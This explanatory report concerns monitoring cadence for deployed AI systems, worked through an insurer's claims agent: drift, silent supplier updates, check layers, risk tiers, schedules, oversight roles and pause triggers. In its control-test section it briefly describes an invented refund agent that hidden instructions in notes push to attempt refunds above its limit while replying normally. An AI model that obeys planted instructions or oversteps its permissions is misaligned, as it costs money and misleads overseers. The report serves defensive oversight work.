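# How often to check a deployed AI system, and what should trigger a response or a pause

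## Why one checking interval is not enough

Organisations that run AI systems test them before release, and careful ones keep checking them afterwards, which is usually called post-deployment monitoring. These checks range from software that inspects each output as it leaves the system to a yearly meeting where managers discuss whether they still want the system. The interval at which a check is repeated is its cadence. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still listed the right cadence as an open question. A single interval is not enough because failures differ in how fast they do harm and how soon anyone can know about them, so a check timed for one kind of failure comes too late or too early for another.

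Suppose an insurer settles small claims with an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software as well as write text. The agent settles 2,000 claims a day and gets about 1% of them wrong, or about 20 a day. Each day, staff pick 50 of that day's claims at random and rework them by hand, which takes two days. On average, they find one wrong claim for every two days' worth of samples.

### How a system that passed its tests goes wrong

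Tests before release happen in controlled settings, and Rao and colleagues point out that no such setting reproduces the variety of real use. A model may also give different answers to the same input. These limits apply from the first day of deployment, but other causes of failure appear later.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or in how well its outputs fit them. Suppose X is a claim as it arrives and Y is the right decision on it. After a hailstorm, the insurer receives far more roof claims than before, so the distribution of inputs, P(X), has changed. If roofers then raise their prices, a bill that would have looked inflated last year is now honest. The right decision on the same claim is different, so P(Y|X) has changed, which specialists call concept drift. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring research, also counts faults in the data supply,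 such as a form whose fields no longer match what the system expects.

The supplier may change the model, which most organisations rent over the internet. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes three places where a supplier can make changes: the model itself, the system around it (hidden instructions, safety filters, the routing of requests) and the surface through which the customer reaches it. Of the nine suppliers examined, five documented a version that customers can pin, meaning they can request a specific frozen copy by name. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service is the one described in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for instance, has offered a model under the same name since May 2024 while changing the version behind it several times.

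Such a change is harder to identify from the customer's side. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) manually ran 25 prompts on several Claude models. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed a test for safe encoding the next day. They suspect a silent change in the supplier's infrastructure, but chance could also explain the result, because identical prompts sometimes passed on one run and failed on another.

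An announced update can also break cases that used to work, even when it raises average accuracy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this for updates within model families on six benchmarks. The share of broken cases may be small. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports 2.3% for the step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash when grading search results with one particular prompt, though another prompt gave much higher rates for nearly all the model families in the study. Settling claims is a different task, but if an update broke 2.3% of the insurer's claims, it would produce 46 new errors a day, more than twice the old total, even if it fixed every old error.

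Some changes come from the organisation itself, such as edits to prompts or permissions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that small differences in a prompt's wording can make a model's output format inconsistent, so that the next program in the chain cannot read it. If someone raises the agent's payment limit to deal with one unusual claim and forgets to lower it, every later mistake can cost more.

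A safeguard can also fail when nothing around it has changed. In an enforcement failure, a filter, permission check or approval step that should have blocked an action did not block it or did not run. This happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that uses a company's own email to answer questions. Customers had set a rule to keep messages labelled confidential out of its answers, but a code error let it use such messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026). The labels and the rule were in place (Underhill, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, 2026), so an administrator reading the settings would have found nothing wrong.

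Users' behaviour changes as well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a study by Anthropic of people who use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom. Anthropic attributes this partly to users coming to trust the product and partly to the product improving, so the trend isn't necessarily a problem. But it means an approval step can weaken without anyone editing it. The insurer's staff, for example, may read the agent's proposals less closely in month six than in week one.

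### How fast a failure does harm, and how soon anyone can know

These failures differ in their harm-onset window and detection time. The harm-onset window is the time between the start of a fault and the first harm it causes. Detection time runs from the start of the fault to the first signal that a person or system registers. If detection takes longer than the harm-onset window, the check can limit the harm but not prevent it. Response time runs from that first signal to an action that limits the harm.

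For the insurer, the main kinds of failure might compare as follows. The times are rough orders of magnitude, and nobody has measured them.

| Failure | When harm begins | When someone can know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a payment it has no authority to make | Within seconds | Within seconds, from the payment record |
| A bad update to the model or prompt | With the next claims, mounting over hours | Minutes if outputs become unreadable; two days or more if decisions are wrong |
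| Drift | Gradually, over weeks | Weeks, as re-checked claims accumulate |
| Higher error rates for one group of customers | With the first claims from that group | Months |
| A purpose that no longer fits | Gradually, over a year or so | When someone asks the question |

A daily check of payments would detect a loss only after the money had gone. Only a block that acts before the payment is sent can prevent the loss, and an alarm within seconds can limit repeats. A bad update allows more time to respond, but the agent settles roughly another 4,000 claims while staff re-check the first ones affected.

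Much of the difference in the last column comes from label delay, the time between an output and the moment someone can know the right answer (the "label"). Two days is a short delay. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives days or weeks for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims, since some frauds surface long after the payout. The insurer's two-day re-check is only a second opinion, because the staff can miss the same fraud that the agent missed.

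*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how late labels delay an alarm. It simulated a classifier that got steadily worse over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, with an alarm set to go off when precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, fell more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it went off several steps late, and with labels a month late, it never went off. That last result is partly due to the design, because a month's delay uses up 18 of the 20 steps. A longer run might well have produced an alarm, but the damage in the meantime would have been the same.

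The insurer can detect some drift without labels by watching the inputs. Solozobov planted changes in a set of about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators caught the drift every time the inputs had changed, but missed concept drift when the inputs had not. If P(X) and the model both stay the same, so do the distributions of the model's outputs and confidence scores, which leaves these indicators nothing to detect. They would therefore miss the roofers' new prices if the bills the insurer received looked the same as before. Solozobov worked alone and used one dataset, but this argument does not depend on the dataset.

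Monitoring inputs also produces false alarms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, warns that shifts in the data may have no effect on performance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites deployed supply-chain models for which every statistical test for a shift was highly significant, but none of the shifts mattered in practice. Watching for a drop in the confidence scores a system attaches to its outputs doesn't work in every case either. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, the new model's confidence was the best predictor of which cases an update broke on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but comparisons between the old and new versions did better on harder mathematics and code.

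Unequal error rates are slow to show for a different reason. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* notes that failures in a small part of the inputs often stay invisible in overall figures. Suppose 5% of the insurer's claims come from one group of customers, and the agent gets 3% of those wrong instead of 1%. The overall error rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. Of the 50 claims that staff re-check each day, two or three belong to the group, so staff find an error in the group about every 13 days, instead of about every 40 at the normal rate. It takes months to tell the two rates apart. A daily comparison between groups would mostly reflect chance, and staff would soon stop reading it.

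Unlike the other problems, a purpose that no longer fits can arise without any malfunction. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes harm caused by failure from harm caused by intended behaviour, where a system meets every requirement set for it and still hurts people. Suppose the insurer approved its agent to handle claims for lost luggage and cracked phones, and a year later most small claims are for medical bills. The agent still follows its rules, so no error rate will show that those rules no longer suit the business.

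### Four activities, and what each can establish

R-BED, a published assurance scheme that nobody has yet validated in practice, separates four activities that people often group together as "monitoring". This separation is useful whether or not the rest of the scheme works, because each activity addresses a different question.

In continuous signal checks, software automatically compares a number, such as payments per minute or the share of claims refused, with a preset threshold and can detect when the number crosses it. In calendar reviews, people check on a fixed date whether the evidence for running the system and the permission to run it are still current. The medical bills are a case for calendar review.

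Control tests use drills or planted faults to check whether a safeguard or monitor still works. The insurer might send the agent a fake claim above its payment limit to see whether the limit holds. The fourth activity is reassessment after a trigger, which is an event or threshold crossing that requires a response without waiting for the next scheduled check. An update, an incident or a change of permissions can be a trigger. Someone then works out which earlier evidence is still valid. In Srivastava's scheme, that depends on what the evidence relied on, so a new model may invalidate tests of the agent's decisions but not a test of the building's alarm phone line.

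People most easily confuse signal checks with control tests, and this can leave a failed control unnoticed. Suppose the insurer's payment filter has blocked nothing for a month. The agent may never have tried to overpay, or the filter may have stopped running four weeks ago. The count is zero either way, so checking it more often will not help. A planted fault would show whether the filter works, at least on that day. Similarly, putting a confidential label on a draft email and then asking Copilot about it would probably have shown whether its control worked. For a route to harm that nobody monitors, Srivastava's rule is to record the absence of a signal as "Unresolved", never as evidence of safety.

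A clean control test doesn't rule out later failures. Srivastava describes an invented refund agent that receives notes with hidden instructions. In 3 of 20 trials, the agent attempted a refund above its limit, and its reply to the customer could still look normal. Testers then forced 25 attempts through to the payment check, and none succeeded. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 25 clean trials is (1 − p)^25, which is still 2.5% when p is 13.7%. The 95% interval for p therefore runs from zero to 13.7%, which is wide for a control that protects money.

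### Layers, tiers and ways of stopping

All the checks on a system that run at the same interval make up a check layer, so the daily checks are one layer and the monthly checks are another. A risk tier is the class an organisation puts a system in according to how much harm it could do. The insurer might put its claims agent in a high tier and a tool that drafts meeting notes in a low one. The tier often determines the checking interval. The agent may get a control test every month and the note-drafting tool one every year, but both systems still have several check layers.

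When a check finds a problem, the organisation can pause, restrict, roll back or withdraw the system. A pause stops the system, or one of its functions, until a named person allows it to resume. For example, the insurer's agent could stop paying claims but keep sorting them for staff. A restriction keeps the system running within narrower limits, a rollback returns it to an earlier version, and a withdrawal removes it permanently. Srivastava groups suspension and retirement under "Stop", but the insurer would prepare for them differently. It would need staff to handle claims for a few days during a pause, and another way to settle them after a withdrawal.

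The right response depends on the fault. A rollback can undo a bad prompt within minutes, but it can undo a bad model update only if the supplier still offers the old version. It doesn't fix drift, because the old version faces the same changed conditions. A restriction can also seem safer than it is. Limiting the agent to 5% of claims reduces the number of people it can harm, but if a hidden instruction can make it overpay, it can still overpay on every claim it handles. Srivastava therefore does not accept a percentage limit alone where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, and asks for a working block, outside the model, on the route by which the harm would happen.

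## Which checks published schedules place at each interval, and who is responsible

Official texts on AI monitoring mostly tell organisations to check their systems regularly and let them choose the interval. Unofficial schedules are more specific. R-BED gives default intervals for every tier. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), engineers at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, give a shorter timetable in *AI Assurance*, with daily tests and further ones after every change. Srivastava presents the R-BED intervals as illustrative defaults that each organisation should set and justify for itself, and Badagi and colleagues support theirs only by argument. The intervals below are therefore proposals that nobody has shown to be right.

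### Two schedules with numbers

Under R-BED, each way a system could do harm gets its own risk tier, so one system can have several. The insurer's agent might have one tier for wrongly refused medical bills and another for badly worded letters. Whoever assigns the tier rates how serious the harm would be without safeguards, from 1 (low) to 4 (severe), and how broad the exposure is, from 1 (narrow) to 4 (broad). They also judge how much evidence there is that the safeguards work, whether that evidence is current, and whether detection could take longer than the harm-onset window. If nobody knows how fast detection is, they assume it is too slow. They then go through six rules in order, and the first one that fits decides the tier.

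| Rule | Condition | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seriousness 3 or 4, and at least one weakness: safeguards without adequate measured results, evidence that is stale or unresolved, or detection that may be slower than the harm | 1 |
| 2 | Seriousness 4 or irreversible harm, with verified safeguards, current evidence and fast detection | 2, never lower |
| 3 | Seriousness 3, with verified safeguards and current evidence | 2 |
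| 4 | Seriousness 2, broad exposure (3 or 4), and weak safeguards or evidence | 2 |
| 5 | Seriousness 2; or seriousness 1 with broad exposure and weak safeguards | 3 |
| 6 | Everything else | 4 |

Tier 1 has the shortest intervals:

| Tier | Signal check | Human review | Control test | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
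| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Every six months | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Annual | Annual | 365 days |

An authorisation is permission to run the system until a set date. When it expires, the organisation has to review the evidence and issue a new one, or stop running the system. The periods in the last column are maximums, because an authorisation can't outlast the evidence it depends on. Tiers 1 and 2 also require independent verification once per period.

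Rule 1 covers more systems than it might seem to. Suppose the insurer rates a wrongly refused medical bill at 3. The customer gets the refusal the same day, but staff need two days to find out it was wrong. Detection is slower than the harm, so this route stays in tier 1 however good the safeguards are. To move it to tier 2, the insurer would have to delay the harm, for instance by holding each refusal until someone has reworked the claim.

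The rules also seem to have a gap. R-BED grades safeguards in four steps: the safeguard exists, someone has reviewed its design, tests have measured that it works, and an independent party has verified those tests. Rule 1 applies to safeguards below the third step, while rules 2 and 3 require verified ones. A route to severe harm could have current evidence, fast detection and a safeguard that has passed its tests, but no independent verification of those tests. Read literally, none of the first five rules covers such a route, so it falls to tier 4 and a person reviews it once a year. Srivastava is unlikely to have intended this, and "verified" may be meant to include measured safeguards. An organisation that adopts the rules should settle this before relying on them.

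Badagi and colleagues organise their schedule by what triggers each test. The tests range from single components, such as one prompt, to the business outcome of the whole system.

| Occasion | What to test | What to do if results get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | All prompts, each on its own | Flag any prompt whose score trend declines by more than 5% over 7 days |
| New model version | All prompts, at every level | Block the release until the component tests are back at their baseline |
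| Changed prompt | That prompt and the later ones that depend on it | Require a test run before anyone merges the change |
| Incident in live use | The affected prompt and the components before it | Work out which level of tests should have caught the fault, and add the case to the test set |

A prompt test uses a stored set of inputs and a standard for judging the answers. The set should include borderline cases, unsafe or adversarial inputs, and inputs that caused failures the team has since fixed, because a new model may undo those fixes. If a team wants to change both the model and the prompts, Badagi and colleagues advise testing the new model with the old prompts first. Otherwise the team can't tell which change caused a fault.

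### Continuous checks

In the continuous layer, software inspects each action or output as it happens and blocks it or raises an alarm if it finds a problem. This layer is meant to catch failures that do harm within seconds or minutes, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, a leak of personal data or a burst of errors.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which advises the government on digital projects, encourages agencies to apply its AI technical standard. The standard's *Agentic AI addendum*, published in June 2026, is stricter about timing than the main standard and requires agencies to continuously monitor each agent and its interactions with its environment. The suggested checks include the sequence of an agent's actions, misuse of its tools and whether it stays within its permitted scope. For example, if an agent is not allowed to delete emails or audit logs, the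 agency needs to watch closely for such deletions.

Most signals don't need checks this fast. Srivastava reserves near-real-time checks for time-critical signals, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 37* asks agencies to define which information is critical enough for a real-time alert. The insurer needs to know within seconds that a payment has exceeded the agent's limit, but it can wait until morning to learn that the agent's letters have become longer.

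Continuous checks compare actions with rules, so they miss a wrong decision that breaks no rule. If the agent refuses an honest claim in a polite, well-formed letter, every count stays normal. Continuous checks also can't reveal that a filter has stopped working, so control tests are used to detect that.

Engineers maintain this software, but its alerts should go to someone who has the authority to stop the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, calls this real-time oversight. A person follows the work as it happens and halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. For example, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient. One person can't check the insurer's whole workload this way, because reading 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day would leave about 14 seconds for each,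 but people can handle the cases that software picks out for them. Gaube and colleagues add that humans are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching, which is another reason not to rely on constant human monitoring.

### Daily checks

Daily checks can help an organisation notice that its system has changed even though nobody there has touched it. Badagi and colleagues run their full set of prompt tests at least once a day to guard against silent updates. In their example, after such an update, a travel assistant sometimes ignores an instruction to recommend non-stop flights first, and nobody identifies the pattern for weeks.

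Stored tests use the same inputs each time, so a lasting change in the results points to the model, the prompt or the software around them. For the same reason, they can't detect drift. The insurer's test set might contain an expensive roof bill that the agent should refuse. After roofers raise their prices, refusing that bill is no longer right, but the agent still passes the test by refusing it. Only live claims can show that the expected answer is out of date.

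The 5% threshold can miss a slow decline. Badagi and colleagues say elsewhere that a prompt whose pass rate has fallen from 95% to 80% over a month deserves investigation. If that decline is steady, the rate falls by 3.5 percentage points a week, or about 4% of its value, so the weekly comparison never flags it. Also comparing each day's result with the pass rate at release would catch it.

R-BED's daily signal check uses figures from live operation, so it can detect a change in the claims themselves, which stored tests can't. It doesn't show whether the decisions are right, so people also have to review real outputs. Badagi and colleagues recommend that people "periodically" review a representative sample, regardless of the automated scores, to find failures that the tests don't cover yet. They don't specify an interval. The insurer's 50 reworked claims a day are a sample of this kind, but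 each result arrives two days late.

Test engineers can automate most of the daily work, but someone has to maintain the tests. Badagi and colleagues want a dedicated team to look after the test sets for all of an organisation's AI products, because writing scoring standards and interpreting trends takes skills that ordinary software testers may not have. The people who run the product should read what the tests flag on the same day. Once they have confirmed that a change is real, the system's owner needs to know about it.

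### Weekly reviews

R-BED prescribes weekly human review only for tier 1, and monthly review for tier 2. A review lets people look at several figures together and notice a slow decline that set off no alarm. Similarly, Badagi and colleagues write that a single failed test run may be noise, but a test score that declines for two weeks needs investigation.

Gaube and colleagues call this work systemic oversight. Overseers use data from many cases, often collected over days or weeks. They try to prevent future harm by retraining the system, redesigning it or changing how staff work with it. In a hospital, a clinical safety officer might notice that a scan-reading tool is raising more false alarms, an increase that no single radiologist would see from their own patients.

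The weekly review is also a good time to check how people and the AI system work together. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires agencies to monitor this, including whether human oversight is effective. The agency suggests that interviews and live observation may reveal more than surveys, which are cheaper. According to Srivastava, if reviewers typically decide very quickly and approve nearly everything, their approval has probably become a formality. The insurer could check for this by comparing the median time staff spend on each of the agent's proposals with the share they approve.

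A weekly meeting can cover only what someone has recorded. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) is a framework based on interviews, workshops and surveys in a Swedish consortium. It cites a review that found most monitoring still concentrates on technical measures such as speed, accuracy and drift, with less attention to fairness, privacy and effects on the business. The framework therefore gives operational duties to business owners, domain experts and legal officers as well as engineers. At the insurer, an engineer would take a fall in appeals as good news, but an experienced claims handler might realise that customers have given up.

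R-BED recommends a short list of figures. Each monitored signal needs an owner, a threshold, a planned response, a link to a particular harm, and evidence that it gives warning before the harm begins. Srivastava considers a number with no link to a harm to be a metric rather than monitoring.

### Monthly and quarterly checks

Control tests take more preparation than reading figures, so they happen less often. In R-BED, testers deliberately cause failures by sending adversarial inputs, overloading the system, cutting off a service it depends on or making the monitor fail. They also plant errors among the cases that human reviewers handle, at a realistic workload, and count how many the reviewers catch. The testers have to count wrongly rejected cases too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

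These tests look for enforcement failures and are worth repeating even if the system hasn't changed. The Norwegian Directorate of Health recommends regular security testing even then, because new vulnerabilities may come to light or someone may have altered the system without permission. A test only covers the failures the testers thought of, and a safeguard can break the day after it passes. Under R-BED's intervals, it could then stay broken for a month in tier 1 or a year in tier 4 unless something else revealed the fault.

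Comparisons between groups of customers also fit this layer, because the evidence accumulates slowly. *Statement 38* says agencies should also look for missing data, such as signs that certain demographic groups aren't using the system. If older customers find the insurer's agent so confusing that they never finish a claim, its error rate won't include them.

People other than the builders should run the control tests. R-BED distinguishes four degrees of independence: the team that builds or operates the system, a separate team in the same reporting line, an independent function with its own reporting line, and an outside party that does not depend commercially on the outcome. If the builders test their own safeguard, the safeguard can reach the third step on R-BED's scale but cannot count as verified.

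The results go to the system's owner and to whoever authorises its use. In tier 1, authorisation expires after 90 days, so the authoriser must decide about once a quarter whether to renew it. Without that limit, a system could keep running under an old authorisation even after a report showed that it had failed a test.

### Annual reviews and audits

Annual checks cover what automated signals don't, such as whether the system still needs all its permissions and whether its purpose is still appropriate. Reviewers can also ask whether staff are carrying out the other checks.

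For banks, the nearest equivalent is validation, which assesses whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other US bank regulators, sets no interval for validation. Timing depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and limitations in the data. The guidance recommends closer oversight of models with a larger effect on the business. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not binding. Davis Polk's *Visual memo* describes it as more principles-based than the guidance it replaced.

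A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The excluded systems are ones whose behaviour a supplier can change overnight. A bank that wanted to run the insurer's agent could still apply the principles, but they don't include a schedule.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits of developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of these developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days to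 comply, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and must assess the company's internal controls and its compliance with the act. From 2028, developers must also send a state agency quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026).

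These duties fall on the companies that develop the models. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, in the version before final passage, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. The insurer doesn't do that when it settles claims with a model it rents. An audit of its supplier could show the insurer something about how the supplier manages catastrophic risk, but not whether the agent pays medical bills correctly.

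The European standards body ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. Its specification TS 104 008 sets out automated, ongoing assessment of whether a system still meets its requirements. Badagi and colleagues report that suppliers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so two consecutive annual audits may well examine different models. But automated assessment can't replace all of the annual checks, because somebody still has to decide whether the agent should be handling medical bills.

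### Who does what

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. The roles they describe include real-time oversight, systemic oversight and compliance oversight, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can hold several of these roles.

Their radiology example shows how the roles connect. A radiologist notices that the tool has marked a healthy scan as a haemorrhage, and corrects that patient's report. Clinical safety officers look for a pattern across such cases, which they may never find if the radiologist corrects the report and tells nobody. A governance committee may then limit the tool to certain groups of patients, while the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor.

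**The person watching single cases** needs enough time to judge them and the power to act. Srivastava gives no credit for human review if the reviewer can't block or reverse the action. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) likewise listed the ability to pause or stop a system's activity when it announced its addendum on agents. Formal authority may not be enough, since Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting the system's outputs quickly. The insurer would undermine its own check if it paid claims handlers by the number of proposals they approve.

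**The team that tracks trends** combines individual reviewers' reports with test results and data from the live system. It can diagnose a fault and propose a change, but it usually shouldn't decide alone whether to accept the remaining risk.

That decision belongs to **the system's owner**, who is answerable for what the system does and can pay for more checks. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) advises British police forces to appoint a product manager who watches for drift and tracks known vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that, under ETSI's specification, each system has named owners responsible for decisions on reducing risk and allocating resources. Where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, R-BED requires that whoever authorises the system be neither its business owner nor the head of the team that evaluated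 it. A head of claims whose budget depends on the agent, for example, has a reason to renew it.

**The independent reviewer** checks everyone else's work. The Federal Reserve's guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. Internal audit has a separate role under the guidance. It evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, generally without repeating the validation. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

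An independent reviewer may still depend on evidence that others produced. Under ETSI's specification, the organisation under audit manages the infrastructure and runs the assessment cycles, and the auditing party evaluates the results. This is practical for continuous assessment, since an outside auditor can't monitor the system all year. But if the organisation measures the wrong thing, even accurate records may mislead the auditor. Having the auditor design some of the control tests would reduce this risk.

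**The supplier** is the only party that knows when the underlying model changes, and it may not tell anyone. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects banks to validate vendor products and monitor their performance. The insurer should seek a contract that provides advance notice of model changes and, where the supplier offers one, a pinned version. It can't leave the checks on its claims decisions to the supplier, because the supplier doesn't know which decisions are right.

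### When a check has no owner

Assigning a check to more people doesn't necessarily ensure that someone does it. Gaube and colleagues tested a template for documenting oversight on four uses of AI, including hiring. The hiring case had two formally designated overseers, and writing down their roles revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, where each person assumes the other will act. The Australian addendum on agents suggests allocating monitoring responsibilities without overlap. Some overlap is useful, as when an independent tester retests a filter the engineers have already tested. It becomes a problem if two people receive the same alert and neither knows who should answer it.

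Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard, agencies "must" monitor drift, safety, security and much else (*Statement 38*), but only "should" decide who receives each alert and by what method (*Statement 37*). An agency could therefore meet the monitoring requirement with a dashboard that nobody is required to check. *Statement 39* partly closes this gap by requiring agencies to give each incident they identify a severity level and deal with it promptly, but it applies only after someone has identified the incident.

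An owner with too little time is nearly as bad as no owner. Suppose the insurer's monitoring team receives 60 flagged claims a day and can examine 40. If it works from the top of the list, the other 20 go unexamined without anyone having decided that they are acceptable risks. Under R-BED, a signal that nobody reviews counts as unmonitored. When capacity is short, the organisation funds checks in order of tier, then seriousness, then exposure. It may not move a route to harm into a lower tier to save work, and it must give the governance committee a list of the checks it can't fund. It also reserves part of the budget for random audits, because checking only where it expects harm would miss harm elsewhere. Srivastava hypothesises that this allocation avoids more harm than spreading the checks evenly or following past frequency, but nobody has tested this.

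### Where the schedules agree and differ

Both unofficial schedules combine fixed intervals with extra tests after a change and call for more effort where the harm could be greater. R-BED sets the level of effort by tier. Badagi and colleagues would test a prompt that blocks unsafe outputs more thoroughly than one that formats text. The Federal Reserve's guidance follows the same principle but gives no numbers.

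Published schedules differ most in how often they repeat tests. Badagi and colleagues test every prompt daily, while R-BED schedules its control tests no more than once a month. Part of the reason is that a stored prompt test may need only a simple automatic comparison, whereas a drill takes staff time and can disrupt the service. Badagi and colleagues also run their expensive tests of whole workflows less often, unless an incident or a change of model prompts them.

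The schedules also differ in how evidence is treated. In R-BED, a test result stays valid until its review date unless something it depends on changes. This works when someone announces the change, but if a supplier silently replaces the model, nobody records a change and the old result still counts as valid. Daily prompt tests can reveal such a change, so an organisation that adopts R-BED with a rented model has good reason to add them.

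Under R-BED's default table, a minor patch to a prompt has no effect on evidence unless that evidence depends critically on the prompt, and even then the evidence needs only a review. Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme doesn't model the cumulative effect of many small patches, and advises organisations to set a limit on it. Badagi and colleagues require a test run for every prompt change. Their rule is safer for the insurer, whose staff might adjust a sentence in the agent's instructions every week.

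The reasons for the intervals vary with the kind of change each author worries about, and none of them leads to an exact number of days. R-BED bases its intervals on how serious the harm is and how fast it arrives, while Badagi and colleagues base theirs on silent updates. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor*, the introduction to the Australian statements, cites changes in the operating environment and the inputs. In the Federal Reserve's guidance, the frequency of monitoring reports depends partly on when new data become available. A bank that learns only after a year whether borrowers repaid gains little from recalculating the default rate daily. The Illinois interval probably comes more from financial auditing practice, since the act requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards".

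### An illustrative schedule for the insurer

The table below is an untested illustration. It places the agent in R-BED's tier 1 because customers receive wrong refusals before staff can discover them. The daily run of stored claims follows Badagi and colleagues, and the other assignments are judgements about this invented case. The insurer would also run the stored claims immediately after every change to the model or prompt, and repeat the relevant control tests immediately after a change of permissions.

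| Layer | Checks | Failures they aim at | What they miss | Who runs them | Who must read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Payment limit, permission checks, data filters, error counts | Unauthorised payments, leaks, outages | Wrong decisions that break no rule; a filter that has silently stopped | Software that engineers maintain | Duty manager, who may pause payments |
| Daily | Stored claims; live figures against thresholds; 50 real claims reworked by hand | Silent model changes, bad prompts, wrong decisions | Fraud that staff also overlook; errors too rare for the sample | Test engineers and claims handlers | Monitoring team |
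| Weekly | Trends in errors, refusals, appeals and approval times | Slow decline; approvals that have become a formality | Harm that no figure records | Monitoring team, with an experienced claims handler | Head of claims, as the system's owner |
| Monthly | Fake claims above the limit; planted errors for reviewers; a forced monitor failure | Enforcement failures, inattentive review | Attacks that nobody thought of; faults that begin after the test | Staff from outside the team that built the agent | Head of claims and the authorising executive |
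| Quarterly | Error rates by customer group; independent verification; renewal within the 90-day limit | Unequal treatment, outdated evidence | Small differences between groups; customers who never file a claim | Monitoring team, compliance officer and independent reviewer | Authorising executive |
| Annual | Purpose, permissions and supplier contract; an audit of all the other checks | A purpose that no longer fits; checks that staff have stopped doing | Changes after the audit | Internal audit or an outside auditor | Board of directors |

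## Published rules for triggers, response times and pauses

Some events can't wait for the next scheduled check, which may be a day, a week or longer away, so organisations write triggers for them in advance. Besides R-BED, three published schemes contain worked examples. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) is a machine-readable format for the rules an AI agent must follow. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) is a supervisory layer that checks what an AI assistant proposes to do in a hospital, such as sending a patient's papers to a nursing home. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) covers robots that work under a certificate. None of the four schemes has evidence from live use that its triggers reduce harm.

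### What a trigger has to specify

A usable trigger has seven parts: a signal, a threshold, a time window, a response, a deadline, a person with authority to act, and a condition for resuming. One of Wu and colleagues' rules illustrates the first three. It counts a patient as unstable if, among other signs, mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. Without the 15-minute window, a single stray reading would set it off. The rule also covers missing data, which a trigger would otherwise treat as normal. If there are no pressure readings and no record of drugs that support blood pressure, it marks the status "unknown" and refers the case to the attending doctor.

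The other parts specify who does what, and by when. The insurer might write: "If any payment exceeds the agent's limit, software stops all the agent's payments within one minute. The duty manager confirms the stop within 15 minutes. Payments resume when the authorising executive has evidence from an independent tester that the limit works again." A rule such as "investigate unusual payments promptly" specifies none of this, so nobody could tell afterwards whether staff had followed it.

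Published schemes leave deadlines vague more often than any other part. Eide and Holt want the longest acceptable response time written into a robot's permission to operate, but they give no figures because the right time depends on the task. In R-BED, if a signal crosses its threshold but no harm results, the risk owner must be told within the tier's review period. Srivastava's default review period for tier 1 is a week, during which the insurer's agent settles 14,000 claims.

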